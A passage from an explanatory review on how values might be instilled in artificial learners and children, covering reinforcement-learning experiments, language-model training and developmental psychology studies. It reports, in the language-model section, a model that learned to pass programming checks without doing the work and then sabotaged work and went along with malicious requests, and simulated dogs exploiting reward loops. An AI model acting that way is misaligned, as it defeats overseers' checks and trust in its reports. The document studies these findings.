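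$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

The fourth version had both the sight and the coupling. Only the two versions with coupling learned to share, so seeing the partner's energy was not enough on its own. The version with coupling alone passed food very often because it couldn't tell when the partner needed it, while the version with both passed food mostly when the partner needed it. The same pattern appeared in two larger worlds, including an open field where accidents sometimes left an agent unable to move until the other one fed it.

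In these experiments the possessor received its partner's exact energy level. People have to work this out from faces and voices, so Yoshida and Man also tried giving each agent an outward "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor learned from its own expression and energy how the two were related, then used this to estimate its partner's energy. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived when the possessor had to carry the food along a row of five squares. Where there are two numbers, they are for two ways of showing the partner's state to the possessor.

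| Possessor | Trained to read expressions | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the partner's state | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Shares the partner's need | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Does both | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

In this world, an agent uses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies when its energy falls to −1, so a partner that starts at zero and gets no food lasts about 333 steps. The possessors in the top row therefore seem to have let their partners starve, however well they could read their expressions.

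Even possessors that had never learned to read expressions kept their partners alive much longer if they had the coupling (lower right of the table), which surprised the researchers. The results varied a lot between runs, and the effect didn't appear in the simpler food-sharing world. If the effect holds up, a fairly inaccurate innate response to another's expression might be enough to start with, like the crude detectors for faces and voices that Turner's commenter proposed.

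Seeing the partner's need may have been useless partly because of how the researchers defined reward. They based it on changes in an agent's own need, which, leaving aside the discount, add up over its life to the difference between its need at the start and at the end. A well-fed possessor therefore loses nothing when the partner's death ends the episode. A reward for every step it stayed alive would have given it a selfish reason to feed the partner, but only while its own life depended on doing so.

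With that qualification, the result agrees with what Byrnes says about the onlooker who watches Ahmed queue. Knowing what somebody needs gives a learner no reason to provide it. The coupling gives the learner a reason, because the designers made another agent's state part of its reward. This is a social instinct in its simplest form. It differs from the spillover Millidge describes, which a learner can unlearn because it is a mistake about the learner's own rewards. The coupled possessor isn't mistaken about its rewards, so more experience only makes it better at helping.

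A robot would find it harder to read people this way. The two agents had identical bodies and turned energy into expressions by the same fixed rule. A robot's body differs from a person's, so practising on its own battery level would teach it little about how a child's face shows hunger.

### When helping gets expensive

In the cookie model, guilt prevents a theft only if it outweighs the gain. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) used the same idea to test motives in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*. They describe a charity volunteer who may only be trying to impress a date. You could test this by sending the date to work somewhere else, or by making the shifts longer, and seeing whether the volunteer still turns up.

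One simulation has a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it, but can't tell yellow fruit from red. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It can't reach the trees, and even at the shrubs it succeeds only 30% of the time. To get help, it has to show what it wants by trying to pick a fruit and failing. The tall agent can then pick the fruit and drop it for the short one. The researchers made helping a greater sacrifice by putting a desert between the yellow fruit and the red. The wider the desert, the more meals the tall agent misses while crossing it.

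The short agent cared only about its own food. The tall agent's reward was

$$r'_{\text{tall}} = r_{\text{tall}} - \beta \max(\tilde r_{\text{tall}} - \tilde r_{\text{short}},\, 0)$$

where $r_{\text{tall}}$ is its reward from eating and the terms with a tilde are running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. The number $\beta$ determines how much the tall agent minds being better fed than the short one. The researchers trained three tall agents, with $\beta$ set to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, in deserts up to 15 squares wide, and then tested them in deserts up to 20 wide. The agent with 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with 0.5 as the desert grew. The agent with 0.25 stopped helping altogether once there was a cost.

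How long the helping lasted thus depended on a number the designers had chosen. Mao and colleagues decline to call the most helpful agent more moral, because an agent that ignored penalties in general would also keep helping. They would need to see that the same agent gives up when a task's penalty grows and nobody else's welfare is at stake. They didn't run this comparison, and they suspect their agents would fail it. The tall agent would probably behave in much the same way if the short one weren't there.

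Disliking inequality isn't the same as caring about somebody. The tall agent could avoid the penalty by eating less, which would leave the short one just as hungry. But the method could be useful for judging a robot's upbringing, because it is often easier to make good behaviour require a sacrifice than to convince a clever learner that nobody is watching.

### Learning generosity by watching

Children pick up many of their family's habits without being rewarded or scolded. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried to give artificial agents a similar ability. They had 300 American adults (190 identified as White and 110 as Latino) play a cooking game. Players scored points by delivering as many onion soups as they could in 60 seconds. A second cook, secretly a program, had to walk further for its onions. Players could help it by leaving an onion on a counter between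 the two kitchens, but this took up some of their time.

In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The gap was much smaller than the variation within either group, and it wasn't statistically significant in later rounds. It is therefore weak evidence about the values of two cultures, but it gave the researchers two sets of behaviour to learn from.

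The experiment used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain what people do. The method assigned values to features of a cooking game, such as "there is an onion on the shared counter" and "the other cook has an onion", and an agent then acted on these values. The agent that learned from Latino players valued sharing more highly than the one that learned from White players, both in the original kitchen and in six new layouts.

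The researchers also gave the agents a different problem, in which each agent received a regular income and had to decide at every step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. The agent with the Latino players' values gave more often. To make this work, the researchers had translated "the other cook has an onion" into "the other agent has the resource" by hand, so the agents didn't discover for themselves that the two situations were alike.

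Inverse reinforcement learning produces a description of what people seem to value, and the researchers then made that description the agent's own reward. The experiment therefore does not contradict Byrnes's claim that watching people changes only what a learner believes. Another programmer could have used the same description to build an agent that predicts who will share and exploits them.

A child adopts the values she observes without anyone installing them, at least when she likes or admires the people who hold them. The players in the experiment also responded to example, sharing significantly more in the third round when the other cook had helped them in the second. If a machine adopted values as readily, the method of Oliveira and colleagues suggests how a particular community could supply them.

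### What people mean by a reward

Most of the simulated learners so far got their rewards from programs that applied a fixed rule. A household robot would get them from people, who reward things for various reasons. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner noticed this difficulty in their own boulder experiment. A human caregiver would probably praise the learner as soon as it moved the boulder, because it had done its part. A simple learner would conclude that moving boulders is the goal, and might keep moving them when nobody needed to get past.

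Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested how people teach by having online participants train cartoon dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. The yard was a three-by-three grid of tiles. The path ran up the left side and along the top to the house in the corner, and the garden filled the other four tiles. After each step, participants could respond with anything from a mild electric shock to a few treats.

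In the first experiment, 39 participants judged 24 single steps, each by a different dog. Many of them rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. A dog that only wants treats can exploit this by walking in laps. It takes three steps along the path, turns down through two garden tiles and comes back out at the start. Four of these six steps, including the one out of the garden, earn a reward, and two earn a punishment. With the participants' average responses, a lap was worth +1.20, on a scale where the best reward for a single step was +1. Reaching the house ends the round, so the dog earns more by doing some laps first.

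Other participants rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which let a dog earn treats by pacing back and forth. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that created at least one loop of this kind. The researchers judged the longer loops using participants' own answers about which mixtures of treats and punishments a dog would like overall, so the participants weren't just misjudging how much a dog minds a scolding.

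In later experiments the dogs really did learn. In one of them, 180 participants each trained a dog for ten simulated days. Some of the dogs maximised reward. Others treated each response as evidence about what the teacher wanted, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a behaviour the teacher might want, and $h$ is everything that has happened so far. $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability the dog assigned to that behaviour before training. Each remaining factor is the probability that a teacher who wanted that behaviour would give feedback $f_i$ when the dog took action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$.

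Participants successfully taught the dogs that tried to infer the teacher's aim. The reward-maximising dogs learned to stay on the path, but usually kept collecting rewards there instead of going into the house. Dogs that planned ahead did worse than dogs that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding loops that let them keep collecting rewards. Participants didn't cut the planners' rewards in response, and if anything gave them slightly more. Ho and colleagues found the same broad difference when the learners looked like preschool children.

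People do adjust their rewards to some extent. When another dog did the task perfectly for seven days, participants gradually gave it smaller rewards, until the six-step lap earned roughly nothing on average. A parent who caught a child gaming a sticker chart for weeks would probably change the chart. But the experiments suggest that a plain reward-maximiser would often learn something its human teachers never intended, even if they watched every step.

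People also seem to interpret punishment this way when they receive it. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect a harmless punishment to be as effective as a harmful one if it communicates the same message. If punishment were only an incentive, a harmless punishment should have little effect.

This makes Alexander's guess about punishment as a moral lesson more precise. A girl who asks what her father is trying to teach her has good reason to choose "never steal" over "don't steal if you'll get caught". Hardly any father wants his daughter to steal whenever he is out, so $P(\pi^*)$ for the second rule is close to zero before he first scolds her.

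But the researchers had programmed the dogs that worked out the teacher's aim to carry it out. A girl could understand that her father doesn't want her to take the car and still take it. If children read scoldings as messages, that could explain how they learn the right rule so quickly, but not why they then want to follow it.

### Language models

Language models talk about right and wrong much more fluently than any of these learners, but they are a poor test of whether upbringing can instill values, because they learn from human writing before any reinforcement learning.

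Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns one extra point whatever the other player does. The researchers replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels so that the model couldn't simply reproduce descriptions of the game from its training data.

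One version penalised the model for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. Within a single round, any penalty above one point makes cooperation the better choice. Another version rewarded the model with the two players' combined score, which is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. The model learned the strategies these rewards favoured, even after earlier training had made it selfish, and some of the strategies carried over to other games. The penalty works like the guilt term $g$, but the programmers had to write it and specify exactly which act would trigger it.

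Bad habits learned on one task can spread to others too. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported on a model that had learned during training to cheat on programming tasks by satisfying the automatic checks without doing the work. The model also became more likely to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging other work or going along with malicious requests. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misconduct continued when it worked on tasks as an agent.

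The researchers could prevent most of the spread by changing how they described the task. When they told the model during training that such shortcuts were acceptable, it still took them but was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. The checks rewarded cheating in both cases, so reward alone can't explain the difference. Shard theory predicts something like this, for the same reason that a child who takes a cookie with her mother's permission isn't practising theft.

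However, the model had read many stories in which people who cheat at one thing turn out to be dishonest in general. It may have connected cheating with other misconduct because human writers do, and the new instructions may have worked by breaking that connection. An agent that had learned only from its own rewards in a household would not have read such stories, so learning to cheat might not lead it to other misconduct, and if it did, similar instructions might not help.

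## Experiments with infants and children

Psychologists can't leave social instincts out of a child, as a programmer can with a learner, so they test babies so young that nobody has taught them much. With older children, they vary how they forbid something, then leave the room and see who still obeys.

### Helpers and hinderers

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom started much of the modern work on how babies judge others with *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Babies aged six and ten months watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. Sometimes a second shape pushed it up from behind, and sometimes a third shape pushed it back down. When the babies could then reach for either the helper or the hinderer, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. Other babies, who saw the same pushes applied to an object that never tried to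 climb, showed no clear preference.

Damian Scarf and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). In the original show, the climber bounced when it reached the top, and babies like bouncing. When Scarf's team moved the bounce to the bottom of the hill, the babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that the climber's eyes made the difference. In her original show the eyes pointed up the hill, so the babies could see what the climber wanted, and she found the preference for helpers only when the eyes pointed that way.

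Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the result. Hamlin and Wynn had reported that 75% of nine-month-olds preferred a puppet that helped another puppet open a box. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to reproduce this and failed both times. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin and found that 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper.

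The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that repeat well-known infant experiments together. For *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and kept the data from 567. When the climber was trying to get up the hill, 49.34% of infants preferred the helper, about what chance would produce. The laboratories had agreed on the method and analysis beforehand, and Hamlin herself took part, so careless replication is an unlikely explanation for the result.

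This doesn't quite rule out a preference for helpful characters. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, point out that analyses pooling many studies, including those that failed to find the preference, still find it overall. But pooling can't include unfavorable results that were never published, so the ManyBabies figure deserves more weight on whether infants reach for the helper after watching the hill scene. Infants could still have a preference in other scenes, or show it more clearly in where they look.

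Woo and colleagues measured where 141 eleven-month-olds looked in three experiments run over Zoom. A puppet lost its ball, and other puppets either gave it back or took it away. Babies looked more at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered. The researchers then made each puppet slightly inconsistent, with four acts of one kind and one of the other. When the inconsistent act came last, only one of the planned analyses showed a preference for the mostly helpful puppet, and the babies didn't seem surprised by the change. When it came first, the babies showed no preference. Real parents and siblings are much less consistent than these puppets, so it is hard to say how useful such a preference would be to a baby at home.

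### Five days after birth

In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested babies about five days old at a hospital in Catania, Sicily, because even a six-month-old has had six months of being fed and picked up by people. Each baby sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen that showed two looping videos side by side, both of plain grey balls.

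In the first experiment, one video showed a ball approaching another, and the second showed a ball backing away. In the next experiment, one video showed a ball trying twice to climb a slope and another ball pushing it up, while in the other video the second ball pushed it down. Half the babies in each experiment saw control versions in which the first ball never moved by itself. The table gives average total looking times, in seconds, over two one-minute trials.

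| | Approach or help | Avoid or hinder | Babies who looked longer at approach or help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach, both balls active | 44.5 | 25.1 | 14 of 18 |
| Approach, one ball inert | 30.6 | 30.8 | 8 of 18 |
| Helping, both balls active | 45.6 | 30.1 | 14 of 18 |
| Helping, one ball inert | 31.6 | 37.5 | 6 of 18 |
| Helping, repeated with new babies | 45.2 | 28.2 | 14 of 18 |

The repeat matters because Geraci and colleagues registered its plan in advance. They meant to repeat the control too, but the lead researcher changed universities and lost access to newborns. The groups are small, and in the first helping experiment the whole difference came from the first minute of viewing. Still, five-day-olds are too young to have been taught that pushing a ball uphill is nice.

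The newborns may simply have preferred characters whose movements match, rather than characters who help. In the helping video, the climber keeps trying to go up and the other ball then takes it up, whereas in the hindering video their movements conflict. Geraci and colleagues accept this possibility and point to evidence that the visual system itself picks up such patterns. An innate preference for coordinated movement would still bias learning towards social events, but it would contain very little morality.

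### What a preference can show about caring

If babies do prefer helpers, the preference could be completely selfish, because a helper might help them. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* opens with the point that all social animals benefit from telling helpful individuals from harmful ones. Like spotting cheats in the card puzzle, this is a skill in judging other people, and someone can have it without caring whether a stranger gets hurt.

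The experiments in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) suggest that babies take help as a sign that the helper cares about the particular individual it helped. Babies may therefore not be judging the helper's character. If so, a baby has no strong reason to reach for the helper, who cares about somebody else. That could be why so many infants in the replications chose at random, although the experiments don't establish this.

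A more hopeful view is that children first pay attention to other people and come to care about them as a result. *The Development of Prosocial Attention Across Two Cultures* treats attention to other people's needs as a prerequisite for helping them. A child who never looks at people in trouble will learn little about trouble, just as a chess program raised by a loving family would learn little from them.

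Reactions to distress are closer to what we mean by caring. Geraci and colleagues cite experiments in which newborns became more upset at a recording of another newborn crying than at a recording of themselves. Some researchers call this primitive empathy, but an unfamiliar cry could equally be more unpleasant to hear, and a baby who feels bad when another cries might just want the noise to stop. Geraci and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which infants as young as three months showed concern for somebody in distress, and those who showed more concern tended to behave more helpfully later.

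### Toddlers who help

By their second year, children can help other people with simple problems. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested whether 24 children aged 18 months would help an adult who, for example, dropped a clothes peg and strained to reach it, or walked into a closed cabinet with his arms full of magazines. He didn't thank or reward anybody for helping, but 22 of the 24 children helped him at least once. They helped much less when he had thrown the peg down on purpose, so they weren't just fetching things.

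The usual test of helping gives a child several chances to notice what the experimenter wants. *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* describes a version for 14-month-olds in which the experimenter drops a pen while drawing. For the first ten seconds she only looks at the pen and reaches for it. For the next ten she also looks back and forth between the pen and the child, and in the last ten she says, "Oh, my pen!" Researchers record whether and how quickly the child hands her the pen. A child who acts in the first ten seconds has responded to the problem itself, whereas one who waits until the end may be responding to something like a request.

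*Why help others?*, a review of research on rodents and young children, describes an experiment in which toddlers aged two and a half chose between two levers. Both levers gave the child a reward, and one also gave a reward to another child. Most toddlers chose the lever that rewarded both children, whether or not the other child had done the same for them. They gave up nothing by choosing it, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do if the other child's reward came out of their own.

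Toddlers also like joining in with whatever adults are doing, and they might hand over a pen for that reason. Researchers can test this by seeing whether toddlers choose to help the person who needs it most. In *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?*, children could help somebody who needed it or somebody who didn't. Children aged three and a half favoured the person who needed help, but children aged one and a half didn't, even though they had looked at both people in nearly every trial. The younger children may have simply enjoyed helping, or they may have cared but not worked out who needed help more.

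Another team measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen when a child is aroused or tense. The pupils responded the same way whether the child helped an adult herself or watched somebody else help. The researchers concluded that children are intrinsically altruistic and just want to see the person helped. The result counts against the idea that children help to get credit, since the credit would have gone to the other person when somebody else helped. *From action to ethics* is sceptical of drawing conclusions about human nature from pupil size, and emphasises that what a child does with other people shapes her brain. A two-year-old has also watched adults pick up many dropped things, so she may be bothered by a pen on the floor rather than by the adult's need for it.

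### Children who enforce rules

Children also start correcting others early. In 2008, Hannes Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello showed two- and three-year-olds a made-up game called "daxing". A puppet then announced that it was going to dax and did something else. Many three-year-olds objected, often in the language of rules, telling the puppet it wasn't supposed to do it like that. Two-year-olds objected too, but less often and less explicitly.

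Marco Schmidt and colleagues later found that three-year-olds who had seen an adult perform an action just once would object when someone else did it differently, as long as the adult had seemed to know what she was doing. Nobody had told the children it was a rule. Amrisha Vaish and colleagues reported in 2011 that three-year-olds also protest when a puppet starts to destroy somebody else's picture.

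No parent had ever scolded these children for daxing wrongly, so past punishment for that act can't explain why they minded. They might have generalised from other games, since a three-year-old has heard "not like that" many times. But the children were ready to see a rule in a single action, with nothing to gain from enforcing it. This goes beyond what the berry-foraging agents did, because the agents needed a great deal of practice.

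However, children find it much easier to enforce a rule on a puppet than to follow it themselves. Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris asked children aged three to eight how they ought to divide some stickers. Even the youngest said that they should share equally, but when they got the stickers, the younger children kept most of them, as they had predicted they would. They knew the norm and would probably have corrected a greedy puppet, but at that age they wanted the stickers more than they wanted to follow the norm.

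### Forbidden toys

In 1963, Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith found signs that a mild threat leaves children with a more lasting reluctance to play with a forbidden toy than a severe threat does. If punishment alone taught children to behave, the severe threat should have had the more lasting effect. They tested 22 preschool children, most of them about four years old. Each child ranked five toys. The experimenter put the child's second favourite on a table, forbade the child to play with it, and left the room for ten minutes. In the mild version he said he would be annoyed if the child touched it. In the severe version he said he would be very angry, and would take all his toys home and never come back. Every child went through both versions on different days.

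None of the children touched the forbidden toy. When they ranked the toys again after the mild threat, eight of the 22 put it lower than before. After the severe threat, none put it lower and 14 put it higher. Most of the children also ranked it higher when the experimenter took the toy away with him, so being unable to play with something seems to make it more attractive, and the mild threat counteracted this.

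Aronson and Carlsmith explained the result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that don't fit together. A severe threat is enough to explain to a child why she is staying away from a toy she likes, but a mild one isn't, and she can instead make sense of her behaviour by deciding that she doesn't like the toy so much.

Jonathan Freedman tested in 1965 whether the reluctance lasts. He forbade boys of about seven to ten to play with an expensive battery-powered robot, using a mild threat for some and a severe threat for others, and left them with it and some much duller toys. Hardly any boys in either group touched the robot. Some weeks later, a different adult gave the boys a drawing test in the same room and let them play with whatever was lying around. Only about a third of the boys from the mild group played with the robot, compared with at least two-thirds of the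 boys from the severe group.

In a control version, Freedman stayed in the room during the first session, and the difference between mild and severe threats disappeared. These boys heard the same words as the others, but the adult watching them gave them an obvious reason to obey, and they later behaved as if that had been their only reason.

In the cookie model, leaving the robot alone was the best choice for both groups of boys in the first session, and the model doesn't predict that a milder threat would work better once the adult had gone. The mild threat seems to have produced something like the guilt term $g$, or at least to have lowered the value of the robot itself. These outcomes differ because a boy who has only decided that robots are boring hasn't acquired a moral rule, and would presumably still steal things that interested him.

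In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper forbade seven- and eight-year-olds to play with a toy, using either a mild or a severe threat. About three weeks later, they played an unrelated game in which they could win prizes by lying about their scores. Children who had obeyed the mild threat were more honest than those who had obeyed the severe one. A lower opinion of the toy can't explain this difference. Lepper suggested that children who resist temptation without much pressure come to see themselves as people who behave well.

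Other psychologists reproduced the lower rankings in the 1960s, but their experiments were small by today's standards, and nobody appears to have repeated the forbidden-toy experiment on the scale of ManyBabies. In 2024, 39 laboratories repeated a related dissonance experiment with nearly 4,900 students, who wrote essays against their own opinions. According to the theory, students who felt free to refuse should have changed their minds more than students who had to write, but they didn't. This makes Freedman's explanation less secure but doesn't refute it, since the students were much older than the children he tested and faced no temptation.

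The method works only if the mild threat is strong enough to stop the child. Otherwise, she gets the toy and learns that nothing happens. Parents rarely know in advance how little pressure will be enough.

### When the punishment comes

In a 1965 experiment, Justin Aronfreed and Arthur Reber varied the timing of punishment instead of its severity. Boys of about nine to eleven repeatedly chose between an attractive toy and a dull one. Whenever a boy went for the attractive toy, an adult said "No" and told him it was for older boys. Some boys heard this as they reached out, and others only after they had picked the toy up and held it for a few seconds. The adult then left each boy alone with a similar pair of toys.

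Boys who had heard "No" while reaching were much more likely to leave the attractive toy alone, though their punishment was no harsher or more certain. Experiments with puppies have given similar results. A reinforcement learner could show the same effect, because early punishment comes before the pleasure of holding the toy and coincides with the decision to reach, so the learner doesn't have to connect a later punishment to that decision. Aronfreed similarly proposed that anxiety attaches to whatever the child is feeling and doing when punished, so a boy stopped early becomes anxious when he merely intends to take the toy.

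Parents mostly punish late, though. The father who finds the toy car in the evening scolds his daughter hours late, and if only timing mattered, she would learn to dislike emptying her pockets. Ross Parke's experiments with younger boys in the 1960s suggest that giving a reason helps. Parke punished the boys with a loud buzzer, either early or late, and told some of them why, for example that the toy might break. Boys who were given a reason were much more likely to leave the toy alone, and the timing of the punishment then mattered much less.

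For a child, an explanation can partly substitute for a well-timed punishment by reminding the child of the theft, so that the child associates the unpleasantness with it. This is consistent with Byrnes, whose doubts about explanations concerned learners without social instincts. The boys Parke studied had ordinary social instincts, and a boy who understands that the toy might break may also care about the person who owns it.

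These experiments measured obedience over minutes, in an unfamiliar room, to an adult the boys had just met. The experimenters monitored what the boys did, and we don't know how many of the boys suspected this.

### Fearful and fearless children

Grazyna Kochanska distinguishes *situational* compliance, in which a toddler tidies up only while her mother keeps prompting, from *committed* compliance, in which the child seems to take on the job as her own. In a 1995 study of 103 toddlers, she and Nazan Aksan found that children who showed more committed compliance with a prohibition on touching attractive toys were also more likely to obey it when alone.

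Kochanska's best-known finding is that the same discipline works differently on different children. She measured how fearful toddlers were, for instance with strangers and odd toys, and how their mothers disciplined them. As the children grew, she tested their consciences by leaving them alone with forbidden toys or with games that were almost impossible to win without cheating. Fearful children tended to develop stronger consciences when their mothers used gentle discipline. Gentleness made little difference among fearless children, but a secure, warm relationship in which mother and child responded to each other predicted a stronger conscience.

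One explanation is that a fearful child already feels bad when she does wrong. Gentle discipline leaves her just uneasy enough to pay attention to the message, while shouting upsets her too much to take it in. A fearless child doesn't feel this unease, so she needs another reason to adopt her mother's rules, and a happy relationship with her mother provides one.

There may therefore be two ways to internalise a rule. One depends on alarm at the thought of misbehaving, like the self-sustaining fear that could make Alexander's cookie story work. The other depends on liking and trusting somebody, which is harder to imagine in a learner to whom people mean nothing. If so, experiments on how to punish fearless children will tell us little, because these children learn rules through affection and trust rather than punishment.

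Kochanska and colleagues also looked for guilt directly, by handing toddlers a treasured object secretly rigged to fall apart and watching their faces and bodies after the "accident". Children who seemed guiltier between about two and four years old broke fewer rules when they were nearly five. Fearful children showed more guilt, and children whose mothers relied on force showed less.

Later studies, some by Kochanska's own group, reproduced parts of this pattern, but not every association appeared in every sample. All of this evidence is correlational. A mother who is gentle by temperament may pass on genes that make her child cooperative, and an easy child is easier to treat gently. Kochanska's findings are therefore good evidence that conscience is related to discipline and temperament in a complicated way, but weaker evidence that disciplining a child differently would change the child's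 conscience.

### Paying children to be kind

Rewards, like punishments, can leave open which rule a child learns. Warneken and Tomasello studied 20-month-olds who had already helped an adult pick things up. Some received a small toy each time they helped, others received praise, and others received nothing. The adult then stopped giving toys and praise. After that, the children who had never received anything helped on 89% of occasions, those who had received praise on 81%, and those who had received toys on only 53%.

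A selfish learner would also stop helping when the toys stopped, but it would never have helped in the unrewarded group, where the children helped most. It looks as if the children had their own reason to help and the toys partly replaced it. A simpler explanation is also possible, since the rewarded children had come to expect a toy and disappointment may have made them less willing to help.

Richard Fabes and colleagues had reported a similar effect of rewards on helping in schoolchildren in 1989, mainly among those whose mothers liked using rewards at home. Julia Ulber, Katharina Hamann and Tomasello found in 2016 that three-year-olds who had been rewarded for sharing later shared less when it meant giving something up. The effect has been found at several ages, though in small samples. It implies that parents can make a child less kind by rewarding kindness. This problem doesn't arise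 for a learner whose only motive for kindness is reward.

### Working out which rule the adults mean

Before a child can care about a rule, she has to work out what it is, and parents rarely spell it out. Shaun Nichols, a philosopher who also runs experiments, argues with colleagues that ordinary statistical reasoning can do this from a handful of examples, without innate knowledge of morality. They rely on what psychologists call the size principle. If several examples all fit a narrow rule, a wider rule becomes less likely, because examples drawn from the wider rule would probably have been more varied. For $n$ examples drawn at random,

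$$P(\text{examples} \mid \text{rule}) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of kinds of act that the rule forbids.

Nichols and colleagues use this to explain why people judge doing harm more severely than allowing it. In recordings of parents talking to young children, they found that nearly all the rebukes concerned something the child had *done*. A child who often hears "don't throw that on the floor" but is never scolded for leaving someone else's rubbish there has good reason to infer a rule that covers only throwing. Adults learning invented rules drew similar conclusions from similar examples.

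Stealing turns out to be an awkward case for this account. Suppose a girl can think of ten kinds of theft, and her father would notice six of them. "Never steal" forbids ten kinds of act, and "don't steal if you'll get caught" forbids six. All the thefts he scolds her for are among the six. After five scoldings, the size principle favours the second rule by

$$\left(\frac{10}{6}\right)^5 \approx 12.9$$

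to one. Pure statistics would therefore push her towards the rule against being caught.

She could avoid this conclusion in two ways. She may have started with a strong expectation about the kind of rule parents teach. If she first thought "never steal" a hundred times more likely, it would still be nearly eight times more likely after the five scoldings. Or she may realise that her father can only scold her for thefts he notices. Both rules then predict exactly the scoldings she has had, so her original expectation doesn't change. Either way, she needs to consider her father's aims or what he can see as well as the statistics, much as the most teachable cartoon dogs considered their teacher's aim.

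Scott Partington, Nichols and Tamar Kushnir (2023) tested how widely children apply a new rule. They showed 120 children aged five to eight violations of an unfamiliar rule, committed either by members of only one of two invented groups or by members of both. The seven- and eight-year-olds used this evidence to decide whether the rule applied to everyone. The five- and six-year-olds tended to apply it to everyone regardless. A bias towards wide rules would help a child settle on "never steal", although a rule that covers more people isn't the same as a rule that covers more situations. The experiment also doesn't show whether the bias is innate, since children could have learned it from the rules they had already met, most of which do apply to everyone they know.

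### From believing to feeling

Statistical learning could teach a child the right rule without making her care about it. To explain why people care, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Innateness in Mind* that evolution adapted people for living in cultures, partly by giving them a "norm psychology", an innate ability to learn their group's norms and desire to follow them for their own sake. Someone who only pretended to share the group's values would have had to be constantly on guard, and others would probably have noticed the pretence.

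Carruthers starts his explanation with placebos. People in pain often feel better after a sugar pill because they expect to, and the brain's reward and punishment networks change accordingly. Wine tastes better to people who think it was expensive, and clean air can smell unpleasant to people who expect body odour. Carruthers thinks these are examples of a general mechanism by which believing that something is good or bad changes how it feels. A child who hears that stealing is bad would first believe it and then start to feel it, and approval and disapproval would later strengthen the feeling.

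If some beliefs do alter wishes directly, Byrnes's argument that explanations only inform has a gap. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the mechanism is an innate learning bias that Byrnes's ordinary reinforcement learner lacks.

In one experiment that Carruthers cites, psychologists told children that one invented group of people was good and another was bad. This changed the children's automatic reactions to the two groups, but repeatedly pairing a group with pleasant or unpleasant things did not. The result suggests that children don't learn these reactions as a simple reward learner would, because it would learn from the pairings and not from being told.

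Carruthers also draws on the choice effect, in which people who have to choose between two things they like equally tend to prefer the chosen one afterwards. Critics have pointed out that the choice may only reveal a slight existing preference. That objection doesn't apply when people choose blindly, without knowing what the options are, and psychologists have found the effect with blind choices in children early in their third year. Carruthers suggests that a child observes her own choice as she would somebody else's, infers that the thing she chose must be better, and comes to like it more. He acknowledges that this explanation is untested.

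This explanation would fit the forbidden-toy experiments rather well. A boy who leaves the robot alone after a mild threat sees himself avoiding it, concludes that playing with it must be bad, and begins to feel that way, whereas a boy who has heard a severe threat can put his behaviour down to the threat. Unlike dissonance, this explanation doesn't require the boy to feel any discomfort.

Carruthers gives another reason to think values acquired this way would last. When an animal stops getting food for pressing a lever, it eventually stops pressing, but a single new reward can bring the habit back immediately. The animal seems to have kept the value it attached to pressing and learned only that the lever doesn't work *here and now*. If moral feelings behave similarly, getting away with a few thefts wouldn't erase a girl's dislike of stealing, but it might teach her that stealing is all right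 in certain places, which is close to learning a rule against being caught.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that evolution shaped this mechanism for learning values. Carruthers argues that the mechanism isn't just a by-product of intelligence, because he knows of no evidence that cleverer people respond more strongly to placebos. But he also calls that literature tangled, so the lack of evidence is weak support. And even if people can learn to like an invented group, that doesn't show they would learn to leave a cookie alone when nobody is watching.

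A child with a strong norm psychology would also internalise harmful norms as readily as a norm against theft, and Carruthers notes that societies have sustained norms as harmful as child sacrifice. This mechanism could explain why children come to follow rules for their own sake, but concern for the classmate who lost her car would need another source.

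## Animals raised by humans, twins, orphans and early brain injury

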